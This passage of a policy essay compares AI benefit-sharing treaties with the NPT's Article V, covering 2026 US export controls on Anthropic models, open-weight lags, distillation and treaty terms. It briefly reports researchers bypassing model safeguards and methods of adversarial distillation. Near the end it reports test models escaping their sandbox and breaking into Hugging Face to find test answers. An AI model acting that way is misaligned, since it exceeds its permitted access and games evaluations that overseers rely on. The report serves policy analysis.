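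The government restored access in stages. Late in June it let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that exporting the models no longer required a licence. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which also covers "deemed" exports, meaning giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New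 De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the government calls its testing framework voluntary.

The US government had made no promise to foreign customers, so it did not break one. But the episode does show a difference between peaceful nuclear explosions and AI services. A country would have kept a harbour dug with a nuclear device whatever happened afterwards, whereas AI services are useful only while they continue, so the supplier keeps its power over a customer for as long as the customer depends on them.

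On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases is exempt. If the draft takes effect, a foreign customer could use a restricted Chinese model that runs in China but would need Beijing's permission to install it in its own country. This resembles Article V's rule on custody, though China asks nothing of the customer in return. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

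### The charge of dependence

Critics had warned about this kind of power before the June order. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that benefit sharing is likely to strengthen the United States and China, because they control most of what there is to share. Other countries have to choose a supplier, which gains influence much as a foreign aid donor does. But countries seeking aid can also turn to middle-sized donors, few of which can supply AI.

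To support this, they cite earlier bargains in which poorer countries supplied genetic material for medical research in return for a share of the resulting products, and usually did not receive that share. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that countries with something to bargain with should set their own terms. For example, India was OpenAI's second-largest market and could demand help with building frontier systems at home as well as access to foreign ones. Wiaterek and Snoeij both later worked on the Oxford framework, which may help explain why one of its pillars is the transfer of technology and skills.

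Dennis and colleagues describe how dependence could turn into coercion. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. Or it could provide a service on good terms, wait until the recipient's economy and public services relied on it, and then threaten to withdraw it. The recipient would then be worse off than if it had never relied on the service. A condition barring the recipient from developing competing models would increase the danger, because it would have no models of its own to fall back on. Dennis and colleagues cite the NPT as a case in which rules that improved security also created a lasting inequality.

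ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI*, a paper for the G7's group of think tanks, describes access to AI as "fragile and reversible" and calls for binding rights of access. It appeared in February 2026, four months before the June order. Leicht proposes a commercial bargain in which allied countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If a company broke the guarantee, the host country could cut off its power.

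The critics are right that suppliers have this power, but refusing a benefit-sharing deal would not remove it. A country that can't afford to build frontier AI already depends on foreign suppliers for the best models, whether it buys access or receives it under a treaty. Open-weight models partly reduce this dependence, which is why most of the proposals that start from fairness favour them. The criticism is much stronger against a deal that asks a country to stop building frontier AI. If a supplier cuts off a country that has made no such promise, that country can start its own programme, though it would be years behind. A country that had given up its programme in exchange for a service would have to break its promise first.

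## Would AI services persuade a state not to build its own frontier AI?

A government can do without its own version of a technology when it wants only the output, can count on the supply, and values nothing else that ownership would bring. AI services meet the first condition much better than nuclear explosions did, but they often fail the other two, especially for the few countries that could afford to build frontier AI.

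Access to a good service may not stop others from building their own. The European Union built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though the signal from the American GPS satellites was free and good enough for most drivers and sailors. It did so largely because the US military controlled GPS and could have withheld it, and partly because Europe wanted the skills and the industry.

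### Who wanted only a harbour

Peaceful nuclear explosions met the conditions for some governments. Madagascar, for example, wanted to clear a rock that was obstructing a harbour. It would have got the same harbour whoever owned the device, and it needed the supplier to be dependable only once.

But the device was also a weapon. A government with no interest in nuclear weapons would have found one expensive and dangerous to own, while a government that wanted to keep the option of a bomb, as India did, valued the device much more than any canal it could dig. Article V therefore appealed most to states that were unlikely to build a device anyway.

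An offer of AI services has the same difficulty. Most countries can't build frontier AI, so they would give up little by promising not to, and the supplier would gain little. The offer matters mainly for countries such as India, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which have researchers and money but no frontier model.

### Why a service looks better for AI

AI services already exist. More than a billion people use AI, and a ministry can buy access today to translate documents or check tax returns. When the United States was promising in 1968 to share the technology of peaceful nuclear explosions, no one had yet used it to dig a harbour.

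Building a frontier model is also very expensive. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, start from an estimate of $480 million for the leading training run of 2025, meaning the hardware and electricity needed to train one model once. They assume that the cost keeps growing 2.4 times a year, as it did from 2016 to 2024:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
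|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

These figures exclude researchers' pay, and a frontier company trains many models, including some that fail. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unreliable. They also cite much higher forecasts, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, who expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. By comparison, the simple Indian weapons programme that American officials priced in 1972 would have cost well under $200 million a year in today's money.

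The economics of training also favour sharing AI models between countries, whereas each nuclear device served only one project. Training a model costs the same whether a million people use it or a billion, though the cost of running it grows with use. A country of ten million people would pay as much as the United States to train an equally good model, and would have far fewer users to spread the cost over.

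However, a government could buy an ordinary subscription without making any promise, so the supplier would have to offer something more, such as a lower price, guaranteed supply or earlier access to the strongest models. Earlier access could be worth a lot. Leicht expects American security agencies to get new models first, followed by trusted companies, most of them American. Other users would get full access only when the next generation was already going through the same process. Tighter restrictions by companies and the US government would make guaranteed early access more valuable, but would also make the guarantee harder to believe.

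### What a service leaves out

The most obvious fear is being cut off, which became more credible in June 2026 when the US government briefly withdrew two models. Abecassis and colleagues describe two risks for a country without frontier AI. If it relies on foreign models, the supplier's government could restrict the service, copy sensitive data that passes through it, or demand worse terms of trade, which they call dependency. If it avoids foreign models, its economy and armed forces could fall behind, which they call weakness.

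They are particularly concerned about public services. A private company that dislikes its AI supplier may be able to switch, but citizens can't opt out of the tax office or the health service, so a government that runs these on a foreign model exposes the whole population to the supplier.

A supplier could also let a customer down without wanting to. Leicht expects American customers to get preference when chips run short. He doesn't think middle powers can solve the problem today by building their own frontier systems, but he argues that they need to keep some ability to build in case their access fails. A team that has never trained a large model can't produce a good one at short notice.

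Military and intelligence uses are a worse fit for a service, whatever the supplier promises. According to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026), India's defence sector is developing "air-gapped" language models, which run on computers with no connection to outside networks. A model on the supplier's computers can't be air-gapped from the supplier. Installing it on a military base would solve that problem but give the customer the weights, which the offer is meant to prevent.

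Intelligence agencies would also reveal a lot through the questions they ask. Even with strong contractual protection, an agency would have to trust that the supplier's government was not reading its questions. A supplier also might not want military customers. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the licence for Meta's Llama models prohibits most military applications, although anyone can download the weights.

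Under the NPT, non-nuclear states agreed to give up a weapon that most had no plans to use, but nearly every army has some use for AI, if only for translation, logistics or protecting its own computers. A ban on building frontier models would make armies depend on the supplier for those uses, while the supplier's own forces would have the best models to themselves.

Governments also want control over language and values. Developers choose what data to train on and what behaviour to reward, and those choices affect every application built on the model. India approved 12 large models and 8 small ones under its national programme, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). ProKerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes the November launch of one such model, trained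 from scratch in India. The ministry's stated reason was to serve India's own technological, linguistic and social needs.

A foreign supplier could do much of this by adapting its model to Indian languages, and India's huge market gives it a commercial reason to. That reason is weaker for smaller languages. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, so ownership of the recordings matters to those communities as well as what the models can do.

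The remaining objection is that a service teaches the recipient very little, as India and Brazil argued about Article V. This matters more commercially for AI, because people who train models start companies, teach students and attract investment, and they tend to move to places where they can do the work. But none of this requires a frontier model. The speech model for te reo Māori is useful though far from the frontier, and a promise that covered only frontier AI would still allow such projects.

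### What governments are paying for

Governments have started their own programmes even though they can buy AI services. India's IndiaAI Mission dates from March 2024 and has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (just over $1 billion), which covers datasets, training, start-ups and safety as well as models. *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), an ANI report of figures that the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw gave to Parliament, lists language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from the company Sarvam, and multilingual models from the group BharatGen.

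By then the government had also granted 237 projects about 9.3 million hours on AI chips, equivalent to running roughly 1,060 chips nonstop for a year. An official told Business Standard, without naming a test, that some of the Indian models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models. That may be true of particular tasks, but it is hard to believe of general ability given so little computing power.

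On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland announced the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, according to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the Élysée, the French president's office. The initiative will be an open, non-profit research laboratory. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chip maker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, and the initiative expects to start with more than €1 billion. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours a year on AI chips, the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously.

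The stated reasons for the laboratory are technological sovereignty, keeping talented researchers in Europe, and funding research that is too long-term for investors and too demanding for universities. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* adds that it is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers and should open in the second quarter of 2027.

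In November 2025, Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government, went further than either programme and proposed that middle powers build frontier models together. They argue that only a joint project can give these countries competitive models and secure access at a cost they can bear. Members would share a few core facilities, contribute money, chips or data, and receive licences to the results. The table compares the proposal with the two programmes that governments have announced.

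| | IndiaAI Mission | European Future AI Initiative | Joint project of middle powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Running since 2024 | Announced; due to open in 2027 | Proposed by researchers |
| Money | A little over $1 billion | More than €1 billion to start | Several billion dollars per model by 2028, and tens of billions for infrastructure |
| Computing | About 1,060 chips for a year, granted so far | About 11,400 chips, for five years | European public computing centres, existing and planned |
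| Main aim | Models for Indian languages and sectors | New lines of research, published openly | Models at the frontier |
| Main reason | Self-reliance | Sovereignty and talent | Avoiding dependency and weakness |

A single leading training run in 2026 is projected to cost about as much as the whole Indian budget, or all of the European laboratory's starting funds. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that American computing capacity was equivalent to about 1.08 million high-end AI chips in October 2025. The European laboratory's share of public computing would be roughly 1 per cent of that, although the chips may not be strictly comparable.

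These programmes show that an available service does not stop governments building models. Governments might still give up frontier AI in exchange for a better service, but nobody has asked them to choose. India can train its own models and also subscribe to American ones. The two programmes also look too small to reach the frontier by scale alone. The European laboratory intends to look beyond large language models, and might be free to carry on under a promise that covered only frontier AI. A budget of about $1 billion suggests that these governments value skills, language and some independence, but we can't infer from it how much they would pay for a frontier model.

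Europe's spending on computing centres is a stronger sign of ambition. The EU invited bids for the centres in July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Commission president Ursula von der Leyen put their cost at about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, November). That is in the range of what one leading cluster would cost in 2028, but it would be split across seven sites. Companies can also use such centres to run other people's models, so the spending does not commit Europe to training its own.

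Abecassis and colleagues argue that only competitive models would protect a country from both dependency and weakness, so neither a good service nor models slightly behind the frontier would satisfy them. Their case that countries could build such models is weaker. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this count includes people who left long ago for American companies and may not want to return. They also concede that the project would need American chips, so a country that built its own model would depend on a supplier for hardware instead of a service. That is still an improvement, since a supplier can end a service in a day, while installed chips keep working for years.

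### The model anyone can download

A country that doesn't trust a foreign AI service can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. States had no similar free alternative to the explosions promised in Article V, because nobody gave away working nuclear devices.

The value of the service depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached an open-weight model's score on an index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

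Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. That lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so a country comparing its models with the best available to the American government should assume a longer lag.

Other measurements give different answers, mostly because they test different things.

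| Who measured | What | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best model | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

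Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's findings. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the gap between open-weight and frontier models on cyber tasks had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests, 8 of them with questions that developers could not see. The lag was longer on those 8, which suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than on new work.

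The gap was once much wider. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gave Meta's Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9 on the tests then in use, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

An offer of AI services is worth less when open models are only three or four months behind closed ones. For many public services, an open model would do almost as well, and the country could keep it even if relations with the supplier broke down. Mozilla estimates that the best open model also costs 60 per cent as much to use as the best closed one. A government would hesitate to make a lasting promise not to build frontier AI in return for a lead of a few months.

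The lead matters more in cybersecurity, where it is also longer. A defender whose model is six months older than the attacker's may miss flaws that the attacker can find. Guaranteed access to the newest models for finding and fixing such flaws would be a much better offer than cheap access to a chatbot. But the same models could be used for attacks, so a supplier would be reluctant to share them.

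Open-weight models suit some countries better than others. Someone has to pay for the chips to run them, and a country without data centres would probably rent chips from a foreign company and so partly depend on that company. A country that distrusts Chinese models would have to use the best American open-weight model, which by Raschka's measure is about three months further behind.

Open weights also give states less reason to build their own frontier AI, and this may matter more than their effect on the offer. A ministry of defence can run an open-weight model on isolated computers. Universities can study it, companies can adapt it, and nobody can withdraw it. This is most of what a service fails to provide, and the country gets it without paying for a training run. Open weights could therefore keep some middle powers from starting frontier projects when no treaty offer would.

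The countries that wanted to keep frontier AI scarce would have little reason to welcome this. A country that runs a strong open-weight model has most of the abilities that the promise was supposed to limit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. The model refused none of the evaluation's tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology. A supplier can add refusals to a service and monitor its customers, but it can't do either for a downloaded copy.

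A government also cannot be sure that strong open-weight models will keep appearing. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for an end to releases as open models approach dangerous levels of ability. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Models already downloaded would still be usable after a ban, but they would soon be outdated. A credible promise of service from each new generation of models would then be worth far more than it is today, though governments would also have more reason to build their own.

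### Could a state call its model peaceful?

A state that had promised not to build frontier AI might still train a large model and say it was for medicine or public administration, much as India said its device was for mining. The claim would be more believable than India's, because a general-purpose model could have civil users from the first day, whereas India never used its device for engineering.

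A state that built its own frontier AI would also gain military abilities. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai, on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software companies use the same skill to find and repair their own flaws, so a developer could not remove it at an inspector's request without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

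In 1966 the United States argued that nobody could learn to make a civil nuclear explosive without learning to make a weapon. The argument fits frontier AI fairly well, but giving up frontier models would be a bigger sacrifice. A state that did so might lose a large industry, whereas the states that gave up civil explosions turned out to lose almost nothing.

American officials hoped in 1972 that offering India a peaceful nuclear explosion service would undercut its pretext for a test. A similar offer of AI services would do less to undercut a state's pretext for building its own frontier AI. Even a government that wanted AI only to improve its hospitals could reasonably refuse the service, because the supplier might later switch it off, whereas a government that wanted nuclear explosions only to dig a harbour had little reason to refuse a reliable supplier.

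Other governments would learn little from a state's refusal of the service if the service was unreliable. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten governments with a military motive would refuse a reliable service, but only one in ten with a purely civil motive. A refusal would then multiply the odds of a military motive by nine. If six in ten of the civil governments would refuse an unreliable service because they feared being cut off, a refusal would multiply the odds by only one and a half.

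India does not need a pretext today, since no treaty limits its models. Unnamed Indian officials told Business Standard that the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely, and that it had already asked the defence sector to review how it could use models from the IndiaAI Mission. The article describes the policy for critical departments only as likely, so the government may not adopt it. But the officials' statements suggest that India would still want its own models for defence even if it were guaranteed AI services for civilian use.

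## How would a promise of AI services have to be written to be kept?

Before relying on a foreign AI service, a government would want to know what the supplier had committed to do. Under Article V, a supplier could deliver nothing and still comply. A stronger promise would specify the service, the amount, the price and the consequences if supply stopped. Suppliers have reasons to resist each of these terms. The hardest reason to overcome is that some AI services are dangerous, so no supplier will give up the right to refuse them, and recipients fear that right most.

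Some draft AI treaties promise only co-operation in sharing benefits. Under the benefits article of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), each party would "collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to spread "potential benefits" around the world. This is weaker than Article V, which requires each party to take measures itself. Mexico persuaded the superpowers in 1968 that a duty to co-operate was not enough.

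### What Article V left open

The drafters of 1968 could promise only potential benefits, because nobody had a working application to share. AI suppliers already have a product, but any model named in the promise would be out of date within months. The promise would have to define the service by comparison, for example as access to a model about as good as the best one on sale in the supplier's own country. A supplier might refuse, because it would be committing itself to export models that it has not built yet and may later consider too dangerous to sell.

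Article V set no quantity or date. The superpowers could safely say that nuclear devices would not be scarce, since hardly anyone was asking for them. AI suppliers can't say the same, because every answer uses chips that could be serving another customer. In spring 2026, according to Leicht, Anthropic was so short of computing power that it was looking for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including one owned by its rival xAI. A recipient would therefore need a guaranteed volume and a starting date, which in a shortage the supplier could honour only by turning away customers at home.

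The price rule would need the most rewriting. Article V excluded research and development from the charge, but American weapons budgets had already paid for much of that work. An AI company has to recover its training costs from its customers. If an AI clause excluded research, the company would have to sell at running cost unless its government paid the difference. The superpowers also promised that foreigners would pay no more than domestic users, and that rule would be easier to apply to AI.

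Article V barred discrimination only among recipients. An AI clause could require the supplier to treat recipients no worse than customers in its own country, but that would not have protected recipients from the American order of 12 June 2026, after which Anthropic withdrew its two best models from Americans as well as foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Recipients therefore also need a guaranteed minimum level of service that does not depend on how the supplier treats anyone else.

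Observers under Article V would have watched the supplier's device. With AI services, somebody would have to check that the supplier delivered and that the recipient was not training a frontier model. Belfield describes two methods for catching secret training runs. Data centres could send auditors anonymised usage reports, or an auditor could send coded challenges to chips chosen at random. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditor does not learn what it is computing. Usage reports could also show how much service the supplier had delivered, though suppliers would dislike regularly disclosing their capacity to outsiders.

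The NPT's ban on nuclear devices took effect at once, while Article V left the terms of supply to a later agreement that the parties never negotiated. Drafters of an AI treaty could attach the service agreement to the treaty and have the recipient's pledge begin on the day the service starts. The supplier would object that the recipient might use the time before then to train the model it was about to renounce. Article V also had no penalty for failing to deliver. Recipients of AI services would want release from the pledge or financial compensation if the supplier failed to deliver, and an outside party to decide when either was due.

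Companies, not governments, hold the models, and the think tank ORF Middle East points out that foreign institutions can't compel an American company to grant access. A government that signed such a promise would therefore have to bind its companies by law or buy the service from them.

### Custody of the weights but not of the answers

A supplier that keeps a model's weights on its own computers has only part of the custody that Article V foresaw. Customers still receive the model's answers and can train a rival model on them, which is called distillation.

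CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four methods of adversarial distillation. A developer can have the stronger model write problems and solutions to train the weaker one, or trick it into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, which companies usually hide. The developer can also have the stronger model remove errors from the training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard tasks so that the weaker model learns which strategies succeed.

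Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

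CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens in a dataset used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. The comparison is weak evidence about R1 itself, because DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, less than 1 per cent.

Nobody knows how much distillation helps. To measure it, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model with and without answers from American models, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. In one project, researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to build 10,750 training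 examples in two languages.

According to Reuters, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, such as better engineering and data. American companies benefit from the official's account because it credits them with part of their rivals' progress. A supplier has good reason to prohibit distillation on either account, and the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict customers from using answers to train competing models.

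The recipient's own pledge would have to cover training on the supplier's answers as well as large training runs. Belfield notes that by 2024 governments had mostly settled on 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training as the threshold for extra scrutiny. Training on another model's answers, known as distillation, takes less computing, so a recipient could stay below such a limit and still get fairly close to the frontier.

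A rule against distillation would be awkward to enforce when the customer is a government. Anthropic looks for patterns such as tens of thousands of nearly identical requests from hundreds of accounts, all targeting one skill. A tax office working through millions of returns could look much the same. To tell them apart, the supplier would want to read the traffic, and few governments would agree to that. Amazon already promises its cloud customers not to pass their questions and answers to the companies that built the models, and CNAS warns that this may hide distillation from those companies. One compromise would be to store the records under seal in the recipient's country, where inspectors accepted by both sides could open them only if the supplier stated a specific suspicion.

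### The right to refuse

Some services are dangerous even if the customer never trains a model. An AI that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital's staff fix them, but it can also help someone attack the hospital. Some help with biology carries the same risk of misuse. Adan and colleagues include the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities in their definition of benefit sharing, so even a generous arrangement would involve refusing some requests.

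Anthropic's two models of June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. For Fable 5, smaller AI systems screen requests for signs of hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many probably harmless requests. After the June order, it tightened them further, and requests they block now go to a weaker model. If a treaty promised "the same model", a supplier could comply by providing Fable 5 to a country whose cyber defenders needed Mythos 5.

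Recipients fear being refused for reasons unrelated to danger, which Mexico in 1967 called "extraneous considerations". *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) describes how European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Anthropic's strongest hacking model on 2 June and lost it ten days later. A private company had granted the access, and a foreign government could revoke it at its discretion. The American government did not publish the order that ended the access, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

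As a fair test for refusals, drafters could let a supplier refuse a service only if it would give users a dangerous ability beyond what other available models offer. Anthropic's account of the order suggests this test. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic then tried several less capable models, including some from other companies, and reported that they could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order withheld an ability that customers could get elsewhere.

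Anthropic has proposed a similar question for rating methods of bypassing safeguards. Its scale also considers how many kinds of attack a method makes possible, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily other people could find the method. A supplier could publish a version of this scale as its criteria for refusals. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that governments negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and remedies, as they already do for energy and defence supplies. The supplier would object that detailed criteria help attackers find the limits, and that emergencies leave no time for consultation.

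An arbiter would also have to apply the criteria. It would judge the supplier, whereas Belfield's proposed agency would judge recipients' safety standards. Washington would be very unlikely to let a foreign panel order it to switch a model back on, or to show the panel secret evidence. But the arbiter could have the smaller power of deciding the consequences of a refusal. The supplier could cut off the service at once and would then have, say, 14 days to justify doing so. If the arbiter was not persuaded, the supplier could still refuse service, but the recipient would be released from its pledge.

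Notice periods could cover other withdrawals. A refusal for safety reasons might take effect immediately, as the June order did, while a withdrawal over a trade dispute or a change in a company's plans might require a year's notice. Suppliers would then be tempted to call every withdrawal a safety measure, which is another reason to have an arbiter.

A supplier could also run the model in a data centre in the recipient's country. Leicht, who proposes cheap energy for such centres in return for guaranteed access, argues that a US government trying to cut off service would anger American companies with investments abroad. But the June order covered foreigners everywhere, so a data centre in Paris would have made the order more expensive for American companies without keeping the service running. Hosting the model abroad also puts its weights at greater risk of theft. Belfield cites a five-level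 security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which no AI company had reached level three in 2024. Level three would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

Access is difficult to stockpile because the supplier's computers produce each answer on demand. A recipient could hold an encrypted copy of a model that would run only after an arbiter confirmed that supply had stopped. This would weaken the supplier's custody of the model, so the supplier would probably offer an old one. But the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the frontier in general ability, so a year-old copy would be worse than a model anybody could download.

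*Sovereign by necessity?* recommends a cheaper precaution for security-critical work: practising the switch from the foreign service to an open-weight model on domestic computers. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends combining import deals with domestic models that stay below the frontier. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that countries will do much the same, and will look for something they could withhold in return, such as critical minerals or cheap energy. A pledge limited to frontier AI would allow all of this.

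### A clause with numbers

Suppose a country of 50 million people pledges not to train frontier models, and a supplier state makes five promises in return. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Promise | How to measure it | How to comply and miss the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's best model is never more than 30 days behind the supplier's best public model | Independent testers score the service as the recipient receives it | Keep the best models off the market |
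| 50 million hours of computing a year on a named type of chip | Auditors check usage reports | Provide the hours at night or after long queues |
| A price no higher than domestic customers of similar size pay | An accountant compares contracts | Give domestic customers free extras |
| Answers to at least 95 per cent of an agreed set of harmless requests | Testers keep the set secret and renew it | Give brief or poor answers |
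| The pledge lapses after 30 days without service in any 12 months | The parties keep a log, and an arbiter settles disputes | Slow the service down without stopping it |

A limit of 30 days makes sense because open-weight models are already only about three months behind. The treaty should measure the recipient's lag from the day a better model is released, rather than use Raschka's method, which counts from the first day any public model reached the recipient's score. Suppose that on 1 March the supplier releases a model that scores 60 and gives it to the recipient the same day, and that it releases nothing better until 10 April, when it releases a model that scores 65. By Raschka's method, the recipient would be 39 days behind on 9 April while using the best model on sale. If the count started on 10 April instead, the supplier would be in breach if the recipient still lacked the new model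 after 10 May.

The guaranteed computing equals about 5,700 chips running nonstop, roughly half a per cent of estimated American capacity in October 2025. If each chip produced a million tokens an hour, the country would get 50 trillion tokens a year, or a million for each inhabitant. The three Chinese companies' exchanges with Claude, at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, would be 0.3 to 0.8 per cent of that. A supplier therefore couldn't prevent distillation by limiting volume, because any amount large enough for a country is far more than a distiller needs.

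The unit used to measure the promised services matters too. Since the newest models tend to cost more to run, a fixed number of chip hours would produce fewer answers with each new generation. A guarantee in tokens would shift that cost to the supplier, which might respond by serving a smaller model.

Suppose domestic customers pay $10 per million tokens and the running cost is $3. If the recipient used its whole allowance, it would pay $500 million a year at the domestic price, but about $150 million under a rule like Article V's, which excludes research and development. The supplier's companies or taxpayers would have to cover the remaining $350 million for each country of that size.

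The suspension of Fable 5, which lasted 19 days from 12 June to 1 July, shows why the last promise needs careful wording. The first promise would not have covered it, because nobody could buy the withdrawn model and the supplier's best public model was an older one. The treaty's 30-day allowance would have to include every day on which the supplier had withdrawn a model without offering one at least as good. The suspension would then have used up 19 of those days and left the supplier 11 for the rest of the year.

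Release from the pledge is a weak remedy for a country that can't build frontier AI. It would be worth more to a country that had kept a team in practice on smaller models, but the supplier might regard that as preparation for breaking the pledge. A recipient could also break the rules on distillation to provoke a cut-off and be released. The pledge should therefore continue if the arbiter finds that the recipient caused the interruption.

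The biggest loophole is the phrase "best public model". Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it internally until September, then sells it at home, and the recipient gets it 30 days later. The supplier has kept its promise, although the recipient is about nine months behind the company. The supplier's own government would have the same advantage if it received new models early.

Drafters could narrow the gap by counting every model that the developer provides to any customer, including the supplier's own government. Mythos 5 would then have counted from the day Anthropic's first partners received it. But few governments would let foreign inspectors learn which models their intelligence agencies use, and a company could still keep a model for its own staff. Drafters could instead release the recipient from its commitments if any other country's public model stayed ahead of the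 promised service for more than 30 days. This would be easy to check and would protect the recipient if the supplier fell behind, but it would not reveal what the supplier was keeping back.

### If a later safety rule bans the service

A comprehensive test ban made Article V obsolete, and the states it was meant to benefit got nothing specific in return. A safety rule could end a promise of AI services in the same way. Such a rule might follow an event like one Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their test.

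*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, is meant to prevent anyone from creating superintelligent AI. It mentions "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI systems only in its preamble. The August 1967 draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also mentioned peaceful nuclear explosions only in its preamble, before Mexico asked for an article on them.

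Diplomats spent years looking for a way to fit civil explosions into a test ban, and Shaker lists several of their proposals. Sweden at first wanted to ban all explosions in principle and allow civil ones as exceptions under a separate agreement. The Soviet Union proposed in 1977 that non-nuclear states should keep receiving explosions under Article V, while the nuclear powers' own civil explosions would depend on a special agreement. The Netherlands suggested in 1971 that if the economic benefits were very doubtful, giving up civil explosions might be better than leaving a loophole for weapons.

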